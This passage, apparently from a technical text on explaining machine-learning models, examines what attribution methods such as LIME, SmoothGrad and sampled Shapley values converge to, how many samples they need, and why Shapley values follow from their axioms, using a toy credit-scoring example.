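Dentamaro and colleagues also tested MUPAX by experiment. They set the regions that each method considered irrelevant to zero and ran the unchanged model on what was left. These are the macro F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and average the result over the classes:

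| Data | Full input | MUPAX | LIME | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music clips, 10 genres | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Photographs, cat or dog | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| CT volumes, COVID-19 or not | 0.82 | 0.88 | – | – | 0.33 | 0.42 |

(Grad-CAM highlights image regions using gradients at a late layer of a convolutional network.)

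With MUPAX, the model did better on part of the input than on all of it. Dentamaro and colleagues suggest that masking removes distracting patterns, and say that the effect needs further investigation. The improvement could also be an artifact, because MUPAX selects masks by their loss against the true label. If the masks for the test inputs were selected this way, they could have given the model information about the correct labels.

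Suppose a photograph of a dog has one patch that adds 1 to the model's score for "dog" and another that subtracts 1.5. The total is −0.5, so the model predicts "cat". MUPAX, given the label "dog", favours masks that keep the first patch and remove the second. The model then predicts "dog", but only because MUPAX used the correct label to choose the patches. The same method would work just as well for a wrong label.

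Two control runs would help settle this. The first would replace the true label in the loss with the model's own prediction on the full input, and the second would replace it with a deliberately wrong label. If the masked model tended to return the wrong labels in the second run, the masks would be encoding them. Until someone runs these controls, I would not treat the rise from 0.93 to 0.95, or from 0.82 to 0.88, as evidence that the limit is a faithful explanation.

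The same doubt applies to the MUPAX test on head X-rays, where a network locates ten anatomical landmarks. Cropping the images with MUPAX to about 42% of their pixels reduced the average error from 13.8 to 9.3 pixels. But if the loss measures the distance from an expert's mark, the crop depends on where the expert put that mark.

A method can also raise its F1 score by keeping more of the image. When Dentamaro and colleagues let LIME keep 15 regions instead of 5, its score rose from 0.90 to 0.92, but they note that it then kept close to the majority of the image, including background. For MUPAX, doubling the patch width to 16 pixels lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.86, and a looser threshold lowered it to 0.71. The convergence theorem covers all of these settings equally.

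### The limit of LIME

LIME also has a convergence theorem, and in this case mathematicians have worked out the limit. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the standard software for tables, which is more complicated than the four-mask version in the toy example. The software divides each feature's range into p bins, by default four, split at the quartiles of the training data. To make an artificial row, it picks a random bin for each feature and then a value inside that bin. The linear model receives only zeros and ones, which record whether each of the row's values is in the same bin as the applicant's.

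The coefficients of this linear model are built from averages over the artificial rows. By the law of large numbers the averages settle, so the coefficients do too. Garreau and von Luxburg proved this for every bounded model, assuming no penalty in the regression. Their formula for the limit can be rearranged into a simple difference:

φⱼ = (weighted average output for rows in the applicant's bin for feature j) − (weighted average output for all other rows).

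The weight of a row is exp(−k/2ν²), where k is the number of features whose bins differ from the applicant's and ν is the bandwidth, or kernel width.

For the toy score, suppose both columns are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the kernel is so wide that all weights are equal. The average debt is 7/8 in the top quartile and 3/8 in the others, and the average of x₂² is 1/3 overall. The attribution for debt is therefore (7/8 − 3/8)·(1/3) = 1/6. The same reasoning gives 7/24 for missed payments, whereas the four-mask version of LIME gave the two features equal attributions.

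All applicants in the same bins get the same limit. An applicant at (0.8, 0.8) has a risk score of 0.512 instead of 1, but LIME gives her the same explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that LIME therefore cannot satisfy completeness. But they prove that a feature the model ignores gets a limit score of zero, which is not true of MUPAX.

Their theorem includes an extremely loose finite-sample bound. For the toy score at the default settings, it requires about 4 × 10¹⁵ artificial rows to guarantee that the coefficients are within 0.1 of their limit with 95% probability. The software draws 5,000 by default, which was enough in their experiments with 10 and 20 features for the average results to match the predicted limits. *GLIME* has a bound for LIME with uniformly random masks that grows with 2^(4d), so each extra feature multiplies the required sample size by more than 16, though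 as with the first bound, far fewer samples may be enough.

### How a setting can erase an important feature

Even with unlimited samples, the explanation depends on settings that the user has to choose. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) studied a version of LIME that weights each row by its actual distance from the input. It explained the model f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, which ignores eight other features. At a bandwidth of 1, the limit coefficients of the first two features were about 11.4 and −4.1. At 0.53, the second coefficient vanished, although the model relies on both features equally.

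The coefficient in this setting is the model's slope multiplied by the difference between two weighted averages of the feature, the one inside the applicant's bin minus the one outside it. As the bandwidth grows, the centre of the weighted sample moves from the applicant's value towards the mean of the data. If the centre passes the midpoint of the bin, the two averages are equal at that bandwidth and the coefficient is zero.

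We can watch this happen with a single feature that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model f(x) = x. An applicant at 0.5 falls into the third quartile, which runs from 0 to 0.674. The formula of Garreau and von Luxburg then gives:

| Bandwidth | Limit coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.11 |
| 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.13 |

The model's output always rises with x, yet the coefficient can have either sign. At a bandwidth of 0.5, the neighbours outside the bin have a higher average output than those inside it, so the negative coefficient is correct as a comparison between bins. But a reader would naturally take it to mean that raising x lowers the output.

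In the default software, the weights depend only on the bins, and Garreau and von Luxburg show that the bandwidth then has no effect on the explanation's coefficients when the model is linear. The number of bins can still make those coefficients zero. For example, if a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and an applicant's value is 1, then with four bins, her bin averages 2.5 and the other three average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the model's slope. With five bins, her bin runs from −2 to 2, and both it and the other four together average 0, so the coefficient is zero whatever the slope. In Garreau and von Luxburg's experiment with a linear model of ten features, changing from four bins to five moved every coefficient close to zero.

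For non-linear models, the bandwidth also matters in the default software. On a wine data set, Garreau and von Luxburg found a coefficient that changed sign as the bandwidth varied. They recommend large bandwidths and consider the default satisfactory.

Other versions of LIME converge to their own limits. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives an explicit formula for the limit for text. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that when the model is smooth, the limit resembles the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores over each superpixel (a patch of similar neighbouring pixels).

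### Choosing the number of samples

A user who accepts the explanation LIME converges to must still decide when to stop sampling. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) uses the central limit theorem to determine when there are enough samples. LIME often selects features one at a time, each time adding the one that correlates most strongly with what the linear model has not yet explained. When two features have nearly equal correlations, sampling noise can put the wrong one first.

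Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be the two highest correlations after n samples, and let s² be the variance of the difference between the quantities that they average. If somebody repeated the sampling, the new gap would be approximately normal around ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ with variance 2s²/n. S-LIME therefore accepts the leading feature only if

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > z·√(2s²/n),

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. If the gap is too small, the same formula gives the number of samples that would make it large enough, and S-LIME starts again with that many. For example, a gap of 0.03 with s = 1 fails the test at 1,000 samples and needs about 6,000. Half the gap would need four times as many. A true tie would need infinitely many, so the user also sets a cap.

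Zhou and colleagues ran LIME and S-LIME 20 times each on one patient from a breast cancer data set. They compared the selected features using the Jaccard index, where 1 means two runs selected the same features. For the top five features, LIME averaged 0.59 and S-LIME 0.85, and S-LIME's first four features were the same in every run. For a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs, LIME averaged between 0.17 and 0.37, and S-LIME never fell below 0.78.

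LIME had 1,000 samples in these comparisons, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 on the cancer data and 100,000 on the sepsis data. Much of the improvement must come from the larger samples. S-LIME is still useful because it provides a way to determine how many samples are needed without repeating the whole experiment. Its test checks whether another run would choose the same feature, so it controls only the sampling error. Zhou and colleagues say this, and warn that a linear model with a few features might not suit the sepsis network. If the user set the bandwidth at which an important feature vanishes, S-LIME would leave that feature out more consistently than LIME.

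### Two methods that share a limit

Methods that look quite different can have the same limit. SmoothGrad draws random points around the input and averages the model's gradients there. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, compared it with C-LIME, a simplified LIME that draws the same kind of points and fits an ordinary linear regression to the model's outputs. C-LIME has no bins, no distance weights and no penalty. If both methods draw their points a from a normal distribution with mean x and covariance matrix Σ, both converge to

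Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)).

For C-LIME, this is the textbook formula for regression slopes. For SmoothGrad, it follows from Stein's lemma, by which cov(a, f(a)) equals Σ times the average gradient when a is normally distributed.

On the toy score at (1, 1), with independent noise of variance σ² in each feature, the average of ∂f/∂x₁ = x₂² is 1 + σ² and the average of ∂f/∂x₂ = 2x₁x₂ is 2, so the common limit is (1 + σ², 2). With very little noise, this limit is close to the ordinary gradient, (1, 2), and missed payments have the larger attribution. The two features tie at σ = 1, and debt has the larger attribution when σ > 1.

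Agarwal and colleagues tested this on small neural networks trained on simulated data and on data about company bankruptcies and online shopping. The two methods gave nearly the same explanations with only about 100 samples, far fewer than the paper's finite-sample bounds require. Agreement between the methods is little evidence that the explanation is right, since they would agree on any smooth model.

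The theorem is stated for any function, but Stein's lemma fails for functions that jump. A decision tree that returns 0 below a threshold and 1 above it has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad gives it a score of zero. C-LIME's score reflects the jump and converges to about 0.4 for an input at the threshold with σ = 1. The result also does not carry over to the default LIME for tabular data, because that version groups feature values into bins.

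### Convergent methods with different limits

By now we have several limits for the same applicant and the same risk score:

| Procedure | Limit for debt | Limit for missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled Shapley values, single-reference | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| LIME for tables, four bins, very wide kernel | 1/6 | 7/24 |
| SmoothGrad or C-LIME, σ = 1/2 | 5/4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad or C-LIME, σ = 2 | 5 | 2 |

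Every one of these procedures converges, and a lender could get either principal reason, or a tie, by choosing among them.

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju give a general account of such disagreements. They treat attribution methods as local approximations, where each method fits a simple model g, usually a linear one, to f over some neighbourhood of the input. Each method has its own neighbourhood, defined as a distribution of altered inputs, and its own way of measuring the misfit. On this account, two methods can disagree because they fit f over different neighbourhoods.

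They also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d(f, G) be the worst error, over all inputs, of the best simple model in the class G. It is zero only if some model in G matches f everywhere. If an explanation g* fits f within a small error ε on one neighbourhood of x₀, there is always another neighbourhood of x₀ on which the worst error of g* is at least d(f, G).

The proof constructs the bad neighbourhood by finding the input where g* fits worst and drawing points evenly from the straight line between x₀ and that input. The worst error of g* on this line is its worst error anywhere, which is at least as large as the worst error of the best simple model.

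In the toy example, when debt is held at 1, the risk score is x₂². The best straight-line fit over the whole range from 0 to 1 is x₂ − 1/8, with a largest error of 1/8. The gradient at x₂ = 1 gives the line 2x₂ − 1. Its error is at most 0.01 between 0.9 and 1, but reaches 1 at x₂ = 0, where the line predicts a risk of −1.

A defender of the gradient could fairly reply that nobody meant it to describe an applicant with no missed payments. The theorem rules out an explanation that is good for every neighbourhood, unless the model is itself simple, but a good explanation may still exist for a neighbourhood that the user has good reason to care about. The lender therefore has to decide which changes to the applicant matter before choosing a method, and cannot use a convergence theorem to decide this.

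The problem remains even when the neighbourhood shrinks to a single point. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if f could be any polynomial, its value and gradient at x₀ do not restrict its values at any finite set of other points, because some polynomial always fits them all. The gradient becomes informative once the user knows a limit on how fast it can change. If the slope in some direction is m and changes at a rate of at most β, any step in that direction shorter than 2m/β will raise the output. A lender who knows nothing about β cannot tell whether such steps are large enough to matter to an applicant.

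## How fast sampled Shapley values approach the exact ones

A lender has to stop sampling at some point and needs to know how far the sampled Shapley values still are from the exact ones.

The exact formula requires evaluating the value function v on all 2^d subsets of the d features, called coalitions. There are 1,024 coalitions for ten features, about a million for twenty and about a trillion for forty. Each evaluation of v runs the model at least once, so with many features the software has to estimate the Shapley values, unless the model's structure allows a faster exact method, as a decision tree's does. The two main estimators are based on two equivalent formulas for the exact value.

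### Random orderings

A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orderings of the features. Permutation sampling estimates this by averaging over n random orderings. For each ordering, the program starts from the empty set and adds one feature at a time, so d + 1 evaluations of v give one marginal contribution for each of the d features. These contributions always add up to v(N) − v(∅), so completeness holds exactly even after a single ordering.

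In the toy example, where an ordering gives (0, 1) or (1, 0), each draw of debt's score has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error after n orderings is 0.5/√n. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, we need 1.96 · 0.5/√n ≤ 0.05, which requires at least 385 orderings. Sampling is unnecessary with two features, since four evaluations give the exact answer, but the standard error also shrinks as 1/√n with forty features.

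### KernelSHAP's regression

The second way is the regression that Lundberg and Lee found. KernelSHAP looks for the additive function closest to v, by minimising

Σ w(|S|) · (v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{j∈S} φⱼ)², with w(s) = (s − 1)!(d − s − 1)!/d!,

over all coalitions except the empty and the full one. The scores must sum to v(N) − v(∅). A short argument shows why the solution is the Shapley value:

1. At the constrained minimum, the derivative of the sum is the same for every score.
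2. Subtract the condition for feature j from the condition for feature i. Coalitions that contain both features or neither drop out, which leaves φᵢ − φⱼ = d · Σ w(|T| + 1) · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j})], where T runs over the sets without i and j.
3. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives the same expression. The two solutions also have the same total, so they are equal.

The sampling version draws coalitions with probability proportional to w and fits the regression to the draws. In the toy example, the only possible draws are {debt} and {missed payments}, and v is 0 for both. A draw of {debt} pulls debt's score towards 0, and a draw of {missed payments} pulls missed payments' score towards 0. If k of the n draws are {missed payments}, debt's score is k/n. KernelSHAP therefore has the same standard error as permutation sampling here, 0.5/√n.

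Mayer and Wüthrich proved that KernelSHAP's error is approximately normal for large n in general, and gave its covariance. Describe a coalition by zeros and ones, zⱼ = 1 if it contains feature j, and let x be the vector with entries zⱼ − z_d for the first d − 1 features. (The last score follows from completeness.) Let e(S) be the misfit of the exact Shapley values at S, that is, v(S) − v(∅) minus the sum of the scores in S. Then

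√n(φ̂ − φ) → Normal(0, J⁻¹KJ⁻¹), with J = E[xxᵀ] and K = E[e²xxᵀ].

The sampling error therefore depends on how far v is from additive. If v is exactly additive, e is zero and the estimate is exact once the draws determine all the coefficients. In the toy example, x is 1 or −1 and e is −1/2, so the formula gives a variance of 1/4 and a standard error of 0.5/√n. A user can estimate both matrices from the same draws to get an error bar without repeating the run.

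KernelSHAP is a consistent estimator, but Mayer and Wüthrich point out that it cannot be called unbiased, a question earlier work had left open. An unbiased estimator must have an expected value, and KernelSHAP has none with three or more features, because there is always some chance that the draws do not determine a unique solution. With three features and ten draws, this happens when every draw is the same coalition or its complement, about once in 20,000 runs. A program can redraw when this happens, so the objection matters more for the theory than for a lender.

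To test the covariance formula, they used four players and v = exp(−0.5z₁ + 0.1z₂ + 0.8z₃ − 0.2z₄) − 1, for which the exact Shapley values are about (−0.603, 0.119, 0.945, −0.240). They ran KernelSHAP 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes, from 256 to 65,536. The spread of the estimates fell in proportion to 1/√n and closely matched the formula even at 256 draws. They also describe the bias as negligible, but their printed formula for it averages absolute errors, which would not isolate bias, so presumably the absolute value belongs outside the average. With only 14 coalitions to sample from, 256 draws cover each one many times, so the test is weak evidence that the formula is accurate when a lender samples a tiny fraction of a million coalitions.

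### Pairing each draw with its opposite

If the program follows each ordering with its reverse, the first pair gives the exact Shapley values in the toy example. One ordering gives (0, 1), the reverse gives (1, 0), and their average is (1/2, 1/2).

Mayer and Wüthrich proved that averaging a feature's marginal contributions over one ordering and its reverse gives the exact Shapley value whenever v contains only single-feature terms and interactions between two features. In one ordering, a feature's marginal contribution is its own term plus its interactions with the features that came earlier. In the reverse ordering, it is its own term plus its interactions with the features that came later in the original ordering. The average is its own term plus half of each of its interactions, which is the Shapley value whatever the ordering.

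Paired KernelSHAP evaluates each coalition together with its complement. If v has no interactions beyond pairwise ones, v(S) − v(Sᶜ) is an additive function of the features in S, plus a constant. The regression then fits perfectly, and d − 1 linearly independent coalitions and their complements give the exact Shapley values.

Another advantage of paired permutation sampling is that if v is a sum of parts that use separate groups of features, even one ordering gives each group the correct total. In one five-feature example, the first two features interacted only with each other. A single pair of orderings gave them their exact scores, −0.8153 and −0.1830, while paired KernelSHAP with 100 draws gave the first a score of −0.8593. The other three scores were individually wrong after one pair, although their sum was right.

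KernelSHAP needs fewer evaluations per draw than permutation sampling. A pair of coalitions takes 2 evaluations, while Mayer and Wüthrich count 2d for a pair of orderings, where d is the number of features. In their ten-feature example, permutation sampling had the smaller error for the same number of pairs, but KernelSHAP did once they adjusted for the number of evaluations.

Interactions among three features can make pairing more or less useful. For example, two rules might each flag an applicant based on three warning signs, with v equal to 1 if the known signs are enough for a flag and 0 otherwise. Each sign's exact score is 1/3 under both rules.

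- The first rule requires all three signs. The last sign to arrive gets the whole score of 1, and in the reverse ordering the first one does. A pair gives (1/2, 0, 1/2), and each score has a variance of 1/18. Two independent orderings would give 1/9, so pairing halves the variance.
- The second rule requires any two signs. The second sign to arrive gets the score of 1, and it is still second when we reverse the ordering. The reverse ordering repeats the first result, so the variance is 2/9, twice that of two independent orderings.

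Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain the difference by splitting v into two parts:

v_odd(S) = [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)]/2 and v_even(S) = [v(S) + v(Sᶜ)]/2.

The Shapley values depend only on the odd part, because the even part's marginal contributions cancel between an ordering and its reverse. Paired sampling removes the even part from the regression, so the even part no longer adds noise to the scores. Under the second rule, v has no even part apart from a constant, so pairing uses up evaluations without reducing noise. The same split extends the result on pairwise interactions to higher orders. For any odd k, a paired regression with all interactions up to order k gives the same Shapley values as one with all interactions up to order k + 1.

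Mayer and Wüthrich also prove that pairing never increases KernelSHAP's asymptotic variance, but their theorem compares n pairs with n single draws, which need half as many evaluations. For the same number of evaluations, their formulas imply that pairing reduces the variance when the misfits e(S) and e(Sᶜ) tend to have the same sign and increases it when they tend to have opposite signs.

Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, give an exact condition for when pairing improves a related estimator, which averages weighted values of v instead of solving a regression. For the same amount of computation, pairing lowers this estimator's mean squared error if the product v(S)·v(Sᶜ) is positive on average, as it is when v is always positive. When v changes sign, pairing can make the estimates worse. The paper's experiments matched the prediction.

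In practice, paired sampling is usually more accurate than unpaired sampling. In the sample-size experiments in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024), pairing reduced the error by a factor of roughly four or more in every setting. Fumagalli and colleagues also found pairing more accurate on all their data sets, though they stress that this is not guaranteed.

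### How many evaluations a guarantee needs

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of permutation sampling for a fixed number of draws, which the normal approximation does not. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, every marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, and 2·ln(2d/δ)/ε² orderings are enough to put all d feature scores within ε of their exact values with probability at least 1 − δ. With 20 features and ε = δ = 0.05, that is 5,348 orderings, or about 100,000 evaluations. The number of orderings grows only with the logarithm of d, but each ordering takes about d evaluations.

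KernelSHAP is harder to analyse because it estimates all the Shapley values with one regression. Musco and Witter obtained a bound by changing how it samples coalitions. Each coalition is a row in the regression, and a row's leverage score measures how strongly the regression can depend on that row. They proved that a coalition's leverage score is one divided by the number of coalitions of the same size, so the scores for each size add up to one. Their method, Leverage SHAP, therefore picks a size uniformly from 1 to d − 1 and then a random coalition of that size, whereas KernelSHAP picks very small and very large coalitions more often.

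With probability 1 − δ, the regression loss of their estimate is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible loss, L. This takes on the order of d·log(d/δ) + d/(εδ) evaluations. A lender wants to know how far the estimated scores are from the exact ones, and their argument also implies that the squared distance between the two score vectors is at most ε·d·L. For a bounded value function, L is at most of order log(d)/d, so keeping the distance below a fixed margin takes on the order of d·log d evaluations.

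They state the bound on the scores differently, as ε·γ times the squared length of the score vector, where γ measures L relative to the spread of the scores. This version does not cover the toy example, because the scores there tie and their spread is zero. In their experiments, the error of all the regression-based estimators rose with γ.

The main weakness of this bound is the factor 1/δ. Reducing the chance of failure from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the second term by 50. According to Li and colleagues, *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers all the KernelSHAP variants, and for one of them it bounds the distance between the score vectors directly, with d/(ε²δ) evaluations. That variant averages instead of solving a regression, and picks size s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(d − s)).

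Li and colleagues then replaced 1/δ with log(1/δ), using an inequality for the whole score vector instead of one for each score. If |v(S)| never exceeds C, they need at most

4·d·D·C²·ln(2/δ)/ε²

evaluations, where D stays below π² for the Shapley value. With 20 features, C = 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to about 730,000, not far below the 1,048,576 evaluations of the exact calculation. With 40 features, the bound stays under 2.4 million, while the exact calculation takes about a trillion.

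The model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the lender can reduce this requirement by subtracting 1/2 from each one. This leaves the Shapley values unchanged but halves C, so the bound for 20 features drops to about 182,000. Li and colleagues' method, Adalina, does something similar by subtracting a running average of v. In their experiments, though, the KernelSHAP variant was sometimes significantly better for Shapley values. They suggest this is because the variant subtracts an amount proportional to the coalition's size.

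In *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) approximate the actual error rather than finding an upper bound on it. They show that many estimators behave as if they used a stand-in function h, whose Shapley values are easy to compute, and sampled only the remainder v − h. For KernelSHAP, h is an additive function. To first order, the mean squared error is the variance of the weighted remainder divided by the number of draws, so a better stand-in reduces the error, as do more draws. They prove that this approximation is accurate once the number of draws exceeds d times a power of log d.

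| Result | What it limits | Evaluations, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Musco and Witter | Regression loss, to within a factor of 1 + ε | d·log(d/δ) + d/(εδ) |
| Chen and colleagues | Distance ε between estimated and exact score vectors, for bounded v | d/(ε²δ) |
| Li and colleagues | The same distance, for bounded v | d·log(1/δ)/ε² |
| Liu and colleagues | Relative error of the formula for the mean squared error | d times a power of log d |

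All four grow almost in proportion to d, compared with 2^d for the exact calculation. Real errors also depend heavily on the interactions in the model. Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators at about 100 evaluations per feature. Their own, OddSHAP, fits a paired regression with odd-order interactions only, and uses a quick tree model to choose which ones to include. These are some of the mean squared errors, which are comparable only within a column:

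| Estimator | Film reviews, 14 tokens | Cancer data, 30 features | Crime data, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.00011 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000032 | 0.75 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.0000042 | 0.13 |
| Fixed design, no interactions of order 5 or more | 0.0016 | 0.00000064 | – |

The fixed design evaluates a prescribed list of coalitions and assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero. The design did best by a wide margin on the tree model for the cancer data, where this assumption was nearly true, but even permutation sampling did better than it on the neural network for the film reviews, where the assumption was false.

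### Drawing each coalition only once

A program that samples with replacement keeps drawing coalitions it has already drawn. In *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, Aanes (2026) compares this with the coupon collector's problem, in which somebody buys packets until they own every coupon. The problem is worse in KernelSHAP because it draws some coalitions much less often than others. With ten features, each coalition of five features has a probability of about 1 in 3,560 per draw. Drawing all 252 of them at least once takes nearly 22,000 draws on average, although there are only 1,022 coalitions of any size to evaluate, excluding the empty and full ones.

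Aanes first fixes how many coalitions of each size to draw, using the expected numbers from a distribution for weighted draws without replacement. The program then picks that many different coalitions of each size at random. Once it has evaluated every coalition, the scores are exact, but an ordinary bootstrap would still show uncertainty because it treats the draws as independent. Aanes therefore estimates the error with bootstraps designed for finite populations.

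Sampling without replacement helps more when the sample covers a larger share of the coalitions. In simple random sampling, the variance without replacement is about 1 − n/N times the variance with replacement, where n is the number of coalitions sampled and N is the total number. The difference is large for 900 coalitions out of 1,022 and almost none for 10,000 out of a trillion. Musco and Witter likewise found that sampling without replacement reduced the error by a factor of between 1.1 and 10 when there were few features, and had little effect when there were many.

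### SIM-Shapley's rate and its bias

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-Shapley*, prove a much faster rate than 1/√n, but it is a rate towards a different limit. Their method works in rounds. Each round draws a batch of coalitions, solves a regression with a penalty λ on large scores, and mixes the result with the previous estimate, which keeps a share t. Their theorem says that the distance to the method's own optimum shrinks each round by the factor

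ρ = tλ/(α + λ),

where α is the smallest eigenvalue of the regression's matrix. This is linear convergence, in which the error falls by a constant percentage per round.

The theorem assumes that the batch size goes to infinity, which eliminates sampling error. In that limit, ordinary regression without a penalty would give the exact Shapley values in one step. The rate therefore describes how quickly the rounds converge and omits the error that makes sampling slow.

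The penalty also changes the values that the scores converge to. Under their update rule with infinite batches, the average score is correct, but each score's distance from the average shrinks by the factor α/(α + (1 − t)λ). With ten features, α is about 0.177. If t = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the distance to the optimum falls by 82% per round, but the differences between the scores at that optimum are 22% too small.

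Fan and colleagues treat KernelSHAP as the ground truth and set the bias aside as negligible in practice. Their main benchmark measures agreement with standard methods by correlation, which ranged from 0.95 to almost 1 for global explanations. Correlation cannot detect this kind of bias, because it does not change when all the scores move towards their average by the same proportion. The ranking does not change either, so a lender who reports only the top features would be little affected. A lender who reports the sizes of the scores should use a small penalty.

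### Error from the background data

All these results take the value function v as given. Under the interventional rule, v(S) is an average over a whole population, but software replaces it with an average over a few dozen or a few hundred background rows. As the program samples more coalitions, the scores converge to the Shapley values of this estimated function rather than those of the population average.

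The Shapley value is linear in the value function v, so the limit is the average of the single-reference Shapley values over the background rows. The standard error of this average is s/√b, where b is the number of rows and s is the standard deviation of a feature's score across rows.

Suppose half of all past applicants are at (0, 0) and half are at (1, 0). The applicant's scores are (1/2, 1/2) against the first kind and (0, 1) against the second, so the correct scores are (1/4, 3/4) and s is 1/4. With 50 background rows, the standard error is about 0.035. Keeping the error to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 97 rows. Paired orderings remove all the error from sampling coalitions in this example, but they don't reduce the error from sampling background rows.

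Repeated runs that all use the same background rows will not show the error that comes from the choice of rows. Benchmarks can also leave this error out. For example, Fumagalli and colleagues defined their value functions for tabular data with 50 background rows, which is a fair way to compare estimators but excludes the uncertainty in the rows. Musco and Witter tested estimators on noisy values of v, and Leverage SHAP matched or beat the others at low and moderate noise. More data may not be enough for the conditional value function, because it requires a model of how the features depend on each other, and errors in that model do not average out.

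### Whether the top features are really on top

A lender who reports principal reasons needs the right ranking of features more than their exact scores. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) addresses this problem. The simplest way to test whether one feature ranks above another is to compute the difference between their scores in each sampled ordering and check whether the average difference is clearly above zero.

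In the earlier run, seven of ten orderings put missed payments first, so debt scored 0.7 and missed payments 0.3. The average difference is 0.4, with an estimated standard error of 0.31. This is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so the lender has no good evidence that debt matters more. The standard error has to be computed from the differences themselves. In this example, one score goes up whenever the other goes down, so computing a standard error for each score and combining them as if they were independent would give a result too small by a factor of √2.

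With 20 features, the lender needs 64 comparisons to be confident that the reported top 4 are the true top 4, because each of the four must rank above each of the other sixteen. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error among these comparisons, so every difference must exceed about 3.2 standard errors instead of the 1.6 required for a single comparison.

Before looking at the results, the lender must also decide when to stop sampling, or else use a test designed for repeated looks. If two features tie exactly and she repeats an ordinary test after every new ordering, the test statistic will eventually cross any fixed threshold by chance, and she would then report a difference that does not exist.

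A test that compares orderings on one fixed set of background rows measures only the error from sampling coalitions. To include the error from sampling background rows, the program can draw a new row at random for every ordering or pair of orderings. Each result is then an independent, unbiased estimate of the population's Shapley values, and the spread of the results reflects both errors. Each ordering also takes less computation, because the program runs the model on one row per coalition instead of fifty.

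## What the Shapley and Integrated Gradients axioms prove

Better sampling brings the scores closer to the exact Shapley values, but it doesn't justify using those values. The usual justification is a uniqueness theorem that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. He listed a few properties that a fair division of a payoff should have and proved that only one rule has them all.

### Four axioms that leave one rule

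The theorem is about rules that take any value function v and return a score for each feature. Mayer and Wüthrich list the axioms:

- Completeness: the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every set S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- Dummy property: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every set S, then φᵢ = 0.
- Linearity: φ(av + bw) = aφ(v) + bφ(w) for all value functions v and w and all numbers a and b.

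We can assume that v(∅) = 0, because adding a constant to v adds a game in which every feature is a dummy, which changes no score. The proof uses unanimity games. For a non-empty set of features T, the unanimity game u_T equals 1 for every set that contains all of T, and 0 for every other set.

1. The axioms fix the scores in u_T. A feature outside T never changes the value, so it gets 0. Take two features in T and a set that lacks both. Adding either one alone leaves the value at 0, so the two are symmetric and get equal scores. The scores sum to 1, so each feature in T gets 1/|T|.
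2. Every v is a weighted sum of unanimity games. Starting from the smallest sets, let m(T) be v(T) minus the weights m(R) of all the smaller non-empty sets R inside T. Then v(S) is the sum of m(T) over all T ⊆ S, which is another way of writing v = Σ m(T)·u_T.
3. Linearity now gives φᵢ = Σ m(T)/|T|, where the sum runs over the sets T that contain i. This leaves nothing to choose, so at most one rule satisfies the axioms.
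4. The Shapley value does satisfy them. In any one ordering, the marginal contributions sum to v(N), a dummy contributes 0, and every contribution is linear in v. Averaging over orderings preserves all this. If i and j are symmetric, i contributes in one ordering exactly what j contributes when the two swap places, so their averages are equal.

The weight m(T) is the part of the value that appears only when all the features in T are present, and the Shapley value divides it equally among them. In the earlier rule, which flags an applicant who shows any two of three warning signs, each pair has weight 1 and the full set has weight 1 − 3 = −2. Every sign belongs to two pairs and to the full set, so its score is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3, as before.

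### Monotonicity instead of linearity

In 1985, Peyton Young derived the same values by keeping completeness and symmetry but replacing the dummy property and linearity with monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w) whenever feature i's marginal contribution to every set is at least as large under v as under w.

If feature i has the same marginal contributions under v and w, monotonicity applies in both directions, so i gets the same score under both. A feature's score therefore depends only on its own marginal contributions. When v is zero everywhere, all features are symmetric and their scores sum to 0, so each gets 0.

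The argument then proceeds by induction on the number of unanimity games in the sum for v, assuming that the rule agrees with the Shapley value on every shorter sum. If some T in the sum lacks feature i, removing that term leaves i's marginal contributions unchanged, so i receives the same attribution as in the shorter sum, which is its Shapley value. The features that belong to every T are symmetric, so they receive equal attributions. By completeness, these attributions must add up to the part of the total not assigned to the other features, so they also equal the Shapley values.

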